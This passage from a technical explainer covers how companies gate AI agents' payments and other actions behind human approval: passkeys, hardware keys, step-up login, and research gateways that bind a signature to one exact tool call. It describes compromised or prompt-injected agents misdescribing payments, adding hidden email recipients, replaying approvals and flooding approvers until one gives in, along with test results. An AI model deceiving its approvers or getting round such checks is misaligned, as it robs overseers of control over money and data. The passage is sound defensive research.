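5. The gateway verifies the signature with the public key it stored at registration.

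An attacker who copies the signature cannot reuse it, since the next approval will have a different challenge. The page's address protects against another common attack, in which a fake login page collects a one-time code and immediately enters it on the real site. A passkey works only for the site that registered it, so a fake page at a different address cannot get a signature that the gateway will accept. The browser and the authenticator enforce this together, so the protection is weaker if the manager approves the payment in a browser that the agent controls.

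Many passkeys synchronise across their owner's devices, which is convenient if the owner loses a phone. But if the agent runs on one of those devices, it may be able to reach a copy. A device-bound passkey on a hardware key avoids this problem because it stays on the key.

### Touches, PINs and fingerprints

WebAuthn distinguishes user presence from user verification. User presence means that somebody physically interacted with the authenticator, usually by touching it. This does not establish who the person was, as the glossary of Corbado, an authentication company, explains. User verification means that the authenticator also checked a PIN, fingerprint or face.

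Requiring a touch on a hardware key still helps against an agent, because software cannot press the button. But if the manager leaves the key plugged into an office laptop, a colleague can press it. By default, WebAuthn requests user verification but accepts a touch alone if the authenticator can't verify the user. A gateway that needs a PIN or fingerprint for every payment must therefore require user verification and check the signed response to confirm that it took place.

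The authenticator normally checks the fingerprint itself by comparing it with a stored template. A match allows the authenticator to use the private key. The gateway receives a signature that records successful verification, but never the fingerprint. Sending the fingerprint would be much less safe, since someone who copied the data could try to reuse it, and the manager cannot change a fingerprint as they would a password.

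The gateway has to trust the phone's check of who is unlocking the passkey. Anyone who knows the PIN that the phone accepts when the fingerprint fails can unlock it, and so can a partner whose fingerprint the manager once added to the phone. The signature shows that someone passed the phone's check, which is usually good evidence that the manager approved the request but does not prove it.

### Codes, push prompts, passkeys and hardware keys

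These methods differ in what they prove and in whether an attacker can relay the proof to authorize a request the person did not intend to approve.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Whether an attacker can relay it | Main concern with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code | Somebody had a valid code | Yes, until the code expires | The agent can read a code typed into its chat |
| Push prompt | Somebody using the phone pressed "approve" | There is no code to relay, but an attacker may be able to trigger the prompt | Repeated prompts can wear the person down |
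| Passkey on a phone | The passkey signed this challenge, usually after a fingerprint, face or PIN check | Not through a fake website | A synced copy may be on the agent's computer |
| Hardware key | The key signed this challenge after a touch, and after a PIN or fingerprint check if required | Not through a fake website | Most keys have no screen to show the request |

A one-time code is the weakest choice for approving an agent's actions, because it contains no information about the action. If the manager reads out a code intended for the 4,800-euro invoice, the agent could use it for a different payment.

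A push prompt is better in one respect, because the answer goes from the phone to the server without passing through the agent. But the person may approve a request they did not start. Attackers already exploit this by sending employees prompts until someone gives in, and Kodathala and colleagues treat a compromised agent that floods its owner with requests as the same attack. A passkey does not prevent it, because the gateway would issue a genuine challenge for each request and a tired manager could sign one.

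### The signing extension in YubiKey 5.8

A YubiKey is a small hardware key made by Yubico. On 21 July 2026, Yubico began shipping keys with version 5.8 of its firmware, the software built into the key. It promoted them for uses that include approving the actions of AI agents (Yubico, 2026). The feature most relevant to such approvals is a signing extension named previewSign.

An ordinary passkey signs the gateway's data together with the page's address and information about the authenticator. This is useful for logging in, but a bank that expects a signature on a payment order would have to interpret the WebAuthn message around it. According to Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics*, previewSign signs the message exactly as the key receives it. It uses a separate credential that does not work for ordinary login, which presumably prevents a website from disguising a login request as a document.

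The simpler signature also proves less, because it does not cover the address of the site that made the request or the authenticator's record of whether it checked a PIN. A bank that needs proof of either would have to get it another way.

Yubico has proposed the extension for the fourth version of WebAuthn, but calls it a preview and warns that it will probably change before the specifications are final. Michael Jones, who contributed to the third version, wrote on the blog self issued in August 2026 that the extension was still a pull request, or proposed change to the specification. Yubico also advises against relying on some related key-generation code in production. Its FIPS keys, which are certified under a US government cryptography standard, still run older firmware that lacks the extension.

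The extension cannot show people what they are signing on a YubiKey, because the key has no screen. When an authenticator lacks a display, W3C leaves it to the connected computer or phone to show any prompts. If the agent controls that computer, the screen could show a payment of 4,800 euros to the supplier while the key receives a different payment to sign. The manager's touch would then produce a valid signature for the wrong payment. Holding the key against a phone that displays the gateway's own page would be safer, because the agent would control neither the display nor the message being signed.

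### Asking for a fresh login

So far the gateway has decided when to involve the manager, but sometimes the bank or another outside service makes that decision. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), which engineers usually call RFC 9470, describes a standard way for a service to require stronger or more recent authentication. In one example, an online shop requires a stronger login for purchases above a threshold, which the shop can set without telling the authorization server.

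Suppose the gateway sends the bank a payment request with a token from the manager's login six hours earlier. The bank refuses the request and returns the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. Its response can also list the accepted kinds of authentication in `acr_values` and the maximum number of seconds since the last login in `max_age`. The gateway passes these requirements to the authorization server, which authenticates the manager again and issues a new token recording the method and time. The gateway then repeats its request with the new token.

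Programs often renew tokens without involving the user, but renewal does not change the recorded login time. An agent could therefore renew its access overnight but could not make the manager's login look recent. If the authorization server cannot meet the bank's requirements, Bertocci and Campbell recommend that it return an error instead of another inadequate token. Otherwise a program could go back and forth between the two servers indefinitely.

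A fresh login is different from a wider permission. An OAuth token's scope lists the kinds of action the token allows. If the manager logged in a minute ago but the token covers only reading account balances, the gateway needs a wider scope. If the token covers payments but the manager logged in six hours ago, the gateway needs a fresh login. RFC 9470 keeps the two requirements separate, although a service can state both in one refusal. A program can sometimes get a wider scope with no person present, for example through scope step-up in the Model Context Protocol.

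Even a token with the right scope and a recent login does not show that the manager approved this payment. Bertocci and Campbell's sample token lasts about 47 minutes and carries the scope "purchase", with no limit on the item or price. An agent with a similar token for payments could make other payments before the token expired. Bertocci and Campbell suggest that a program may do better to keep its older token for routine requests and use the stronger one only when a service requires it.

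The usual RFC 9470 process sends the manager through a browser. If the agent operates that browser, it may be able to read what the manager types. RFC 9470 leaves the login method open, so a company could instead use Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) to reach the manager's phone and ask for a passkey there. CIBA requests can include `acr_values`, so the gateway could also pass on the bank's authentication requirements.

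### Products and standards for agents

Most of these parts are available, but the standards and products that would combine them for agents are less advanced.

| Standard or product | State |
|---|---|
| CIBA | Final specification, September 2021 |
| RFC 9470 | Published standard, September 2023 |
| WebAuthn Level 3 | Completed standard, August 2026 |
| YubiKey 5.8 | On sale since July 2026 |
| previewSign | Preview feature in YubiKey 5.8 |
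| IBM, Auth0 and Yubico design | Announced by March 2026, with no release date for the complete system |
| FIDO Alliance standards for agents | Work under way since April 2026, with no specification in the announcement |

Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting co-wrote a Yubico blog post describing the joint design. An IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine either lets it proceed or escalates it. A company might escalate transfers above a certain amount or payments to a new recipient. When an action is escalated, Auth0, which sells identity software, uses CIBA to send the request to an approver, with details such as a $500,000 transfer to a named vendor. For the riskiest actions, the approver would also tap a YubiKey.

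A tap alone cannot prove that a specific, verified person authorised the action, although Kaul presents it as proof. The system would have to ask for a PIN or fingerprint to distinguish the approver from someone else holding the key. It would also need to tie the signature to the transfer, since an ordinary login signature does not show that the approver agreed to send $500,000.

On 28 April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that develops passkey standards, announced a working group on agent authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The group will address how people can authorise an agent without giving it their passwords or keys, and how a service can tell that an agent is acting for a particular user. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists technical extensions and best practices among the group's planned work.

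A second group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents. It is starting from Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a system for recording what a user authorised. Google and Mastercard have contributed these designs for the group to review and change, so neither design is a FIDO standard yet.

Commercial products are appearing before those standards are ready. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the company Token had introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. In a statement accompanying FIDO's announcement, Jeff Malnick, an executive at the password-manager company 1Password, argued that the hard problem is now connecting a person's intent to an agent's action in a way that different organisations can verify, rather than inventing new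 cryptographic tools.

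## Binding an approval to one exact action

Even a genuine passkey signature from the finance manager can authorise the wrong payment if it covers only a login or the agent's current session. The agent could also use the approval twice or describe the payment falsely when asking for it. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if it commits to exactly the action that runs. Effect binding makes an approval valid for one exact action, so any change to the action voids it.

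### Dynamic linking in European payments

Banks had this problem long before AI agents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires dynamic linking, which makes an approval code valid only for the amount and payee that the customer agreed to. The bank must also accept each code no more than once and protect what the customer sees on the screen from tampering.

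When a customer approves a batch of payments, the rule requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this would let a compromised agent move money from one supplier in the batch to another without invalidating the code, although the bank's general duty to protect payment details may prevent that. Banks may skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to 30 euros if such payments since the last check total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. Without a cumulative limit like this, an agent could avoid authentication by splitting a large payment into many small ones.

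The EU is replacing the payments law behind this rule. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the new texts on 29 October 2026. Parliament still has to act. The law firm Arthur Cox expects the main regulation to apply 21 months after it enters into force, so the 2018 rule will probably remain in use until at least late 2028.

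Dynamic linking covers only two details, which is reasonable for a bank transfer. An email has recipients, copied recipients, a subject, a body and sometimes attachments, and an attacker could do harm by changing any of them.

### Agent Step-Up

Agent Step-Up (ASU), a gateway that Kodathala and colleagues published in October 2026, extends dynamic linking to every argument of a tool call. They built it mainly as a reference for comparing other approval designs and do not present its cryptography as new. Microsoft, for example, had already specified approvals tied to a digest of the action.

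When the accounts agent asks to pay the supplier, the gateway first puts the call into a standard form, D. A simplified version for the invoice might look like this:

```
{
  "tool": "pay_supplier",
  "effect": "pay",
  "payee": "supplier's account number",
  "amount": "4800.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "session": "0001",
  "expires": "15:10"
}
```

The full version also records the type of each argument, the user, the agent and the time of the request. It leaves out the agent's stated reason for the payment. The gateway rejects any unexpected argument for the tool and allows at most one amount and one currency. This prevents a call from combining a large amount with a negative one so that a program adding them gets a small total.

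The gateway then computes a digest of D:

`h = SHA-256(canonical JSON of D)`

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a short value called a digest, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. JSON, a common text format for structured data, can represent the same data with different field orders or spacing, and each variant would produce a different digest. Canonical JSON fixes the order and spacing, so the same D always produces the same h.

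The digest goes into the challenge that the manager's passkey will sign:

`c = SHA-256(canonical JSON of {tag, h, id, n, g})`

The tag is a fixed label for ASU approvals, id identifies this request, and n is a nonce, a random value that the gateway uses only once. The last field, g, is empty unless the manager also agrees to allow similar payments later. The fields are named because joining the values alone would be ambiguous. For example, an id of 12 followed by a nonce of 3 would look the same as an id of 1 followed by a nonce of 23.

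The gateway sends the challenge to the manager's phone along with an approval card made from D. If the manager approves, the passkey signs a message containing c, and the gateway verifies the signature. The agent receives only the id, not the card or the challenge, and later presents the id to have the payment carried out.

Changing the amount to 48,000 euros would change D, and therefore h and c, so the manager's signature would no longer match. ASU also prevents the agent from making the change, because the gateway executes the D that it stored. If the agent presents the id with different arguments, the gateway refuses to run anything. The gateway marks the approval as consumed in one indivisible step, so two requests that arrive together cannot both trigger the payment. The company's auditor can later check the signature using only the manager's public key and the gateway's registered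 name.

The gateway takes about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needs approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the approval, so nearly all of the delay comes from the network and the person.

At least one company, Kite, has shipped something similar. According to its *Passkey security overhaul* (2026), a list of changes to its wallet and agent-session software, high-risk actions such as sending money now need a fresh passkey signature. The challenge depends on the type of action, its target and a digest of its parameters, and the software blocks replays. Operators can switch off each of these checks, so a customer would need to know whether theirs are on.

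### When the same call has a different effect

Running the stored call has the effect the manager approved only if nothing it depends on has changed since the approval. Suppose the payment tool accepts a supplier number instead of an account number. The manager approves a payment to supplier 17, and then someone changes that supplier's account number in the company's register. The call and its digest are still the same, but the money goes to a different account.

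*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (Zhang, 2026) calls this problem "stale consent". It can also arise when a database query matches more rows than before or a mailing list gains members. Zhang collected 1,377 valid tool calls that language models proposed in four simulated settings. When the user approved the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of these calls had an unsafe effect broader than the user had approved.

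Zhang's system, EffectGuard, does a trial run to find what the action would affect and asks the user to approve that result. Just before execution, it checks that the actual effect stays within what the user approved. EffectGuard allowed none of the unsafe effects and blocked no harmless ones. Refusing to proceed after any change to the data also prevented the unsafe effects, but it blocked harmless actions. Replacing every reference with a specific value before asking for approval was possible in only 49.0% of cases and still missed some unsafe effects.

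ASU does some of this work before it computes the digest. For example, it turns a relative file path into a full one, and if the gateway itself will carry out the action, it follows symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. For payments, the safest choice would be to include the account number itself in D. EffectGuard's approach is harder to apply to systems that offer no trial run, probably including many outside services.

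### Who writes the approval card

Binding does not help if the manager approves the wrong payment. A compromised agent could request a payment to an attacker's account and describe it as "Pay the supplier's invoice, 4,800 euros". If the phone shows only this description, the manager will probably approve, and the passkey will correctly sign the attacker's payment.

Trusted rendering prevents this because code outside the agent's control produces the approval card from the actual call. In ASU, the gateway makes the card from D, and the agent's explanation appears only in a collapsed box marked untrusted.

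Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the difference with an email. A user asks an agent to send a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address but leaves it out of its description. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the request when they read the agent's description, and all refused it when they saw ASU's card, which listed both recipients in the title.

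A card made from the actual call can still mislead the approver. An attacker might push the harmful part of an argument off the screen with thousands of invisible characters, or give an argument a name that looks like one of the gateway's own labels. ASU shows invisible characters as a marker with a count and keeps names chosen by the agent in a separate section. It puts every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title, and warns the approver about a recipient they have not used before. It also displays text differently from other kinds of value, so that two different actions do not produce identical cards.

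Google's Agent Payments Protocol shows that a system can bind an approval to one exact action and still display that action ambiguously. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the protocol rejected every attempt to tamper with the payment a user had authorised. The display flaw is in its sample approval card, not in the signed authorisation. The protocol identifies the merchant by an ID, but the card shows a name that the merchant chooses, so two different merchants could look the same to the user.

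*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) applies trusted rendering to a browser agent. Web pages control the labels on their own buttons, so the browser reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form it is about to submit. It shows these details in its own frame, where the page cannot draw, and checks the action again before carrying it out in case the page has changed.

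Irshad and colleagues tested this on 24 scenarios with several open-weight models and a simulated user. The card reduced the attack success rate from between 68% and 100%, depending on the model, to zero. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, and the card wrongly blocked none, so the agents themselves presumably caused the other failures. The design depends on the security of the computer that runs the browser and produces no signature, so it offers less protection than ASU if an attacker takes over that computer.

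### Actions that the gateway cannot interpret

A payment is easy to show on an approval card because a person can understand the amount and payee. A shell command may run a script, download a program or contain encoded text, so an approver who sees the exact command may still not know what it will do. ASU flags commands that contain inline code, but the approver still has to judge them.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) studies this problem for coding agents and uses the term "consent integrity" for four conditions. Trusted software must base its description of the action on the action itself, and the description must include every fact that matters for security. The agent must not be able to alter the approval screen or respond to it. Nothing except the approved action may run under that approval.

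No program can explain every possible command, so Weng relaxes the requirement to include every relevant fact. If the software cannot determine what a command does, it must label the command "uninspectable" and prompt the user, and must not present it as safe. Weng's prototype decodes hidden text, reads scripts before they run and tracks which files came from the internet.

Weng tested it on two public collections of commands. One lists 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, for instance to read protected files. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use.

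| Outcome | Misuse of ordinary programs | Normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user or flagged the command | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Labelled the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let the command through without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The label "uninspectable" was therefore more common on normal commands than on harmful ones. Users would learn very little from it about whether a command was dangerous, and would see it so often that they might well start approving commands without reading them.

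All of the harmful commands that passed silently used programs on Weng's list of trusted tools. A shorter list would let fewer of them through but would interrupt the user even more. Weng concludes that any software that examines only the command faces this trade-off. Better analysis can reduce both problems somewhat, and one set of changes cut the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%.

An earlier version of the prototype let no harmful commands through on a set that Weng wrote but missed common kinds of misuse outside it, which is a good reason to give more weight to the public collections. The prototype also assumes that the agent cannot bypass it and that the approval screen is secure, but Weng built neither protection. Kodathala and colleagues built a separate approval screen, but most of their examples are actions like payments and emails, which are much easier to describe.

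### The formal proof

Kodathala and colleagues also checked ASU's protocol with Tamarin, a program that either proves a statement about a mathematical model of a protocol or finds an attack that disproves it. In their model, the attacker chooses every tool call, sees every signature and can send any message to the gateway, over an unlimited number of sessions.

Kodathala and colleagues gave Tamarin 53 lemmas, which are statements to prove or disprove, and every result matched their prediction. Not all of the lemmas are guarantees about ASU. Some describe weaker designs, such as accepting a "yes" in the agent's chat, where they expected Tamarin to find attacks. Others check that the model allows legitimate payments, since a system that never paid anyone would satisfy most security rules.

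The most important results for the invoice are that the payment runs only if the manager approved that exact payment, and that each approval causes at most one payment. Tamarin also proved that an auditor with the manager's public key can confirm which digest the passkey signed. The proofs use up to three assumptions, and Tamarin found an attack when Kodathala and colleagues removed any one of them.

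The first assumption is that the manager decides from the gateway's part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation. Otherwise, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice, and a manager who believes the description will approve it. The signature would still be valid for the payment of 500, so it would be evidence against the manager if they later disputed the payment.

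ASU's proof also assumes that only the phone's owner can register the first passkey for an account. Otherwise, a compromised agent could register its own passkey first and approve its own payments, so ASU requires a one-time registration token that reaches the manager outside the agent's channels.

The remaining assumption is that the approval page accurately shows what the passkey will sign. A compromised page could show the supplier's payment while the passkey signs a different one, a risk shared by hardware keys that have no screen. An auditor could still prove what the passkey signed, but not what the manager saw. In ASU's design, the agent has no access to this page, but an attacker who took over the gateway would.

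The rule that each approval works only once needs none of these assumptions. When Kodathala and colleagues removed the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use property failed. Replacing the passkey with a key shared between the parties broke only the auditor's proof, a drawback macaroons also have.

The proof covers the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it. The proof also assumes that different actions always produce different cards, which Kodathala and colleagues checked separately with software tests.

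### Tests with simulated approvers

In the ASU experiments, Kodathala and colleagues used programs that imitate different kinds of approver, and later language models, instead of people. One program compares the whole card with the user's task, and they describe it as doing this better than any person could. Another reads only the prominent parts and makes mistakes at assumed rates, such as missing a change to the first part of an email address 20% of the time. Others imitate approvers who are careless, get tired or believe whatever the agent writes.

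The main tests consisted of 27,108 trials that combined these approvers with 28 attack variations and nine approval designs, including a one-time code, an agent-written card and ASU. In each trial, a fully compromised agent used one attack technique, and a simulated record of payments, emails and file changes showed whether the attack had succeeded.

Four of the attacks took place after the person had approved. The agent changed the arguments, reused an approval, extended a standing permission to a new recipient, or redirected a file link. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and none succeeded against ASU. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that ASU's design makes this result almost inevitable, but the tests show that the software implements the design correctly in these cases.

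A separate experiment used 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. The agent replayed the benchmark's correct calls for the user's task and inserted the attacker's calls before the last important one. It then falsely described each attack as the action the user was expecting. The results depended heavily on what the simulated approver read:

| Simulated approver | Agent-written card | ASU card | ASU card without the agent's explanation |
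|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the card with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's explanation | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded. The fall from 0.54 to 0.03 is ASU's most favourable result, because it assumes an approver who compares the card perfectly. The remaining 3% of attacks used actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page. For an approver who believed the agent, ASU's card made no difference until Kodathala and colleagues removed the explanation. This suggests leaving the explanation out unless people need it, even though ASU collapses it by default.

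The experiments also tested a card that showed only the payee and the amount, much like dynamic linking. When the agent described its actions truthfully and the approver sometimes missed details, 20% of attacks got past this card, compared with 6% for ASU's full card. The shorter card left out an email's subject, body and any extra recipients. It should do better on the supplier's invoice, where the payee and amount are most of what matters.

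### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send approval requests to a model instead of a person, so Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models from nine companies. Each model saw the user's original request and an approval request for one action, and had to approve or refuse. Of the approval requests, 23 were attacks and 11 were harmless. The models judged each approval request from the agent's description, from ASU's card, and from the card without the agent's explanation, making 6,120 decisions in total.

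The models refused 30% of the attacks when given only the agent's description, and 98% when given ASU's card. Every model improved with the card, and the weakest refused 90% of the attacks. The test's design partly explains the 30% figure, because the agent's description often contained nothing suspicious. In one case, an attack and a harmless request had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart by description alone.

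Attacks that replaced a value with a similar one, such as an account number with digits swapped, were the hardest to catch from the card. The models still refused 88% of these, but they could compare the card with the user's exact request. A finance manager looking at an account number on a phone may have nothing to compare it with.

The card also made the models refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they read the agent's description. Most of these refusals occurred because Kodathala and colleagues had used placeholder text instead of real message contents in their tests, and the card displayed it. In 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals, the models cited the placeholder, for example because the agent seemed to be sending dummy text instead of the report. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%, although 11 harmless requests are too few to reliably estimate the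 rate for a real company.

The placeholder explains little of the improvement on attacks. The models would have caught 92% of attacks from the card even if every refusal that mentioned the placeholder counted as a miss. They did about equally well with and without the agent's explanation on the card, unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent. These results apply to automated approvers, and a tired person reading the same card could behave quite differently.

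### The second device

Kodathala and colleagues tested what the separate phone adds by comparing ASU with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no phone or signature. The two gave the same results in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver, and in every AgentDojo test. The other three differed because only ASU offered to allow similar actions in future. This option helped the approver who sometimes missed details, but it raised the rate of successful attacks from 0.30 to 0.70 for the careless one.

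The experiments could not have shown the phone's main benefit, because the attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display. They also provided no evidence that people notice more when they read the card on a separate device. The reasons for using a phone to approve large payments are instead the threat model and the signature that the phone provides for an auditor.

### Flooding and fatigue

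ASU did much less to stop an agent that kept asking. In the flooding test, the agent made up to 30 different harmful requests in one session, and the simulated approver sometimes missed details. The attack always succeeded without limits on requests, and still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time with them, depending on the settings.

ASU allows only one pending card per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. But a few attempts may be enough to get a harmful card approved. An approver who wrongly accepts one harmful card in five has about a 49% chance of accepting at least one of three. The measured rates therefore depend largely on the error rate Kodathala and colleagues assumed, and each comes from only 20 trials. Every other design that bound the approval to the action had the same weakness, because the approver did approve the harmful request.

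People might pay more attention to approval requests if they receive fewer of them, so Kodathala and colleagues ran another 21,840 trials in which each request made the simulated approver more likely to accept the next one. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway required approval for every action and in 62% when it required none. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%, but most of the attacks that still succeeded used actions that no longer required approval. The ranking of these policies changed when Kodathala and colleagues varied how quickly the approver tired, so a company would need to know how its own staff respond to repeated requests before choosing one.

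## What an approval can unlock

So far, the finance manager's approval has made a gateway run one stored payment. An approval can also have the harness offer the model a new tool, let a separate server use a password or key on the agent's behalf, or give the model looser instructions and fewer safeguards. Ordinary code can enforce a change in tools or credentials, but a change in instructions works only if the model follows the new text, which depends on its training.

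### Hidden tools and forbidden tools

The company can limit the accounts agent's use of its bank account at four levels:

- Tools: while the agent sorts receipts, the harness leaves the payment tool off the list it sends to the model.
- Calls: the harness offers the tool but holds each call for approval.
- Arguments: the gateway accepts a call only if the payee is in the supplier register.
- Results: the gateway reports whether the payment went through, without returning the account's balance or history.

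Limits on what a tool returns matter because the results go into the prompt. A bank statement includes payment references written by outsiders, which could contain injected instructions. The agent might also copy the company's balance into an email later.

An injected instruction may still lead the model to call a payment tool that the prompt forbids, but the call fails if the harness has removed the tool. The harness must also reject calls to any tool missing from the current list, because a model can output the name of a tool that appeared earlier in its context.

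In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) tested a method that decides which tools to show the agent at each step. In their system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), every tool must have a description that gives its risk level, the facts that must be true before it can run and the facts that become true afterwards. A risky tool also needs an authorization fact. For example, the email tool stays hidden until the system has recorded that somebody confirmed the recipient.

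RACG looks for a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the user's goal, and picks the one with the lowest score:

`score = number of steps + λ × total risk`

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator chooses λ, and at the default of 2, RACG will accept up to seven extra safe steps to avoid one high-risk tool. It then shows the model only the next tool in the sequence. If that tool is risky and its authorization fact is missing, RACG hides it and offers a tool that can establish the fact, such as a request for confirmation. If no trusted tool can do so, RACG shows nothing risky and asks for outside help. The manager's passkey approval would fit here, although Iyer and Suresh Babu did not connect RACG to a real credential check.

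The evaluation used 182 simulated tasks and about 100 tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authorization to use it. Each of these 80 tasks had three injected instructions, making 240 attacks. The agent in the main test was a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool.

| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Unauthorized exposures per task | Attacks that succeeded |
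|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Tools that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% |
| Next step towards the goal, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% |
| RACG with λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five methods, but only 89% when λ was set to 0.5, because RACG repeatedly selected short routes through risky tools and then withheld those tools.

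Most of the improvement came from showing only the next useful tool. The risk check removed the remaining 25%, a figure that reflects the benchmark's design, since Iyer and Suresh Babu included a risky shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks. Seven hosted language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same result, 25% without the risk check and 0% with it. This is weak evidence of how well those models resist injection, because the test forced them to pick a tool where it could, often from a very short list. RACG used about 17% more tokens, the units of text a model processes.

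The simulated authorization was also much weaker than a passkey. In the benchmark, reading an email was enough to confirm the recipient of a reply, and even to approve deleting the email. When Iyer and Suresh Babu let injected text forge the authorization facts, the attack success rate went back up to 25%. RACG does not check how the agent uses a tool once it appears, so the company would still need limits on the payee and amount.

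### The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

Tools often need credentials, which many developers give directly to the agent. In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) call this "authorization by exposure", because the agent gets a secret that works for many actions when the user wanted only one. They cite an audit that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages).

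The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) gives the secret to a custodian, a program separate from the agent. The custodian performs one approved operation and returns only the result. The Agent Step-Up gateway also keeps credentials away from the agent, but its designers have to trust the machine that stores them. In SUDP, the custodian cannot decrypt its stored secrets until the approver's device supplies a key.

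The custodian encrypts all its secrets with a key K. It then encrypts K with another key, W, and erases W. The phone can recreate W from the output of the manager's passkey, using a WebAuthn extension for pseudo-random functions. Given the same input, the passkey always produces the same output, which nobody else can predict.

For the supplier's invoice, SUDP would work as follows:

1. The agent makes its usual call to the bank, with a harmless reference in place of the credential. Software outside the agent turns the call into a standard description, o, which includes the payee, amount and expiry time.
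2. The custodian creates a random value, r, that it will accept only once, and sends it to the manager's phone with o.
3. The phone displays the payment. If the manager approves, the passkey signs a digest of o and r, and in the same operation produces the output that the phone needs to compute W.
4. The phone sends the signature and W to the custodian over an encrypted channel that the agent cannot read.
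5. The custodian marks r as used, recomputes the digest and verifies the signature.
6. It uses W to decrypt K and K to decrypt the bank credential, then makes the payment and tells the agent the result.

The signed value is:

`β = H(label, r, H(o))`

H is a hash function and the label is a fixed string. As in Agent Step-Up, any change to the payment after the manager approves it invalidates the signature. A thief who copied the custodian's disk would get only encrypted data.

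Yu and colleagues prove that the agent never receives reusable authority, meaning anything that would let it act more than once without new approval. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on three conditions that a company must meet itself. The description must include every detail that affects what the bank does, the phone must display it accurately, and nobody may add anything relevant afterwards. Nobody has yet checked the proof by computer, which Yu and colleagues leave to future work. Kodathala and colleagues did run such a check for Agent Step-Up, using Tamarin.

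A call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test simulated the passkey in software and involved no human approver.

Yu and colleagues list five remaining weaknesses. An attacker who controls the custodian while it is making a payment can read the decrypted secrets, so Yu and colleagues recommend hardware that protects a program's memory. An attacker who controls the passkey can approve anything. When several people have passkeys for the same store, a passkey that nobody uses keeps its old W indefinitely, and each approval briefly exposes everyone's W to the custodian. Finally, the manager may approve a harmful payment even though the phone describes it correctly.

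SUDP also allows a standing approval, which can be used any number of times until a set time. Yu and colleagues suggest it for routine work such as reading an inbox. The custodian presumably has to keep W for that whole period, which would give an attacker longer to steal it.

The result of an approved operation can itself give the agent authority that it can reuse. Suppose the custodian signs a document and returns the signature to the agent. If the signature does not specify its recipient and purpose, the agent might be able to use it elsewhere. Yu and colleagues therefore require the approval to fix the exact message, its intended recipient and the context in which the signature is valid.

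### 1Password for Claude

The password-manager company 1Password offers a simpler form of credential custody. Its browser integration for Anthropic's Claude launched in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic’s Claude* (2026). The details below come from 1Password, which reports no attack tests of the design.

When Claude needs to sign in to a website, it sends 1Password a request and may add a short reason. The 1Password desktop app treats the request as unverified and displays matching logins in its own window. If the user approves one, the app sends that login through an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension. The extension fills in the password only on a website saved with that login, then submits the form. Claude doesn't read the page during this process. If the sign-in fails, the extension clears the password from the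 page before Claude resumes reading.

Claude sees the title, username and website of each approved login, and whether the sign-in worked. Each new agent session needs a new approval, and the extension deletes its copy of the password within nine hours.

1Password's approval covers a login, whereas SUDP's covers an action. If the accounts agent signed in to the bank through 1Password, it would never see the password but could still click anything on the bank's website. By Yu and colleagues' definition, it would have reusable authority until the session ended. 1Password acknowledges that its guarantees do not cover what an agent does after signing in. The company using the agent would have to rely on Claude's safeguards and on the bank's own check for each payment.

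The approval window also appears on the computer where Claude runs. 1Password accepts that an attacker who can run programs under the user's account may interfere with the window, so the design would not protect against the attacker that Kodathala and colleagues assume.

A second product, Credential Broker, supplies credentials to automated software and agents when they need them. 1Password (2026) announced it in June as a private beta and aimed for a general release in late 2026. The beta was initially for GitHub Actions, which runs programmers' automated jobs. In Anthony's *1Password limits AI agent access with task-based verification* (2026), the company's technology chief, Nancy Wang, compares an agent to an intern whose work a manager checks before assigning the next task.

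### Looser instructions and trained refusals

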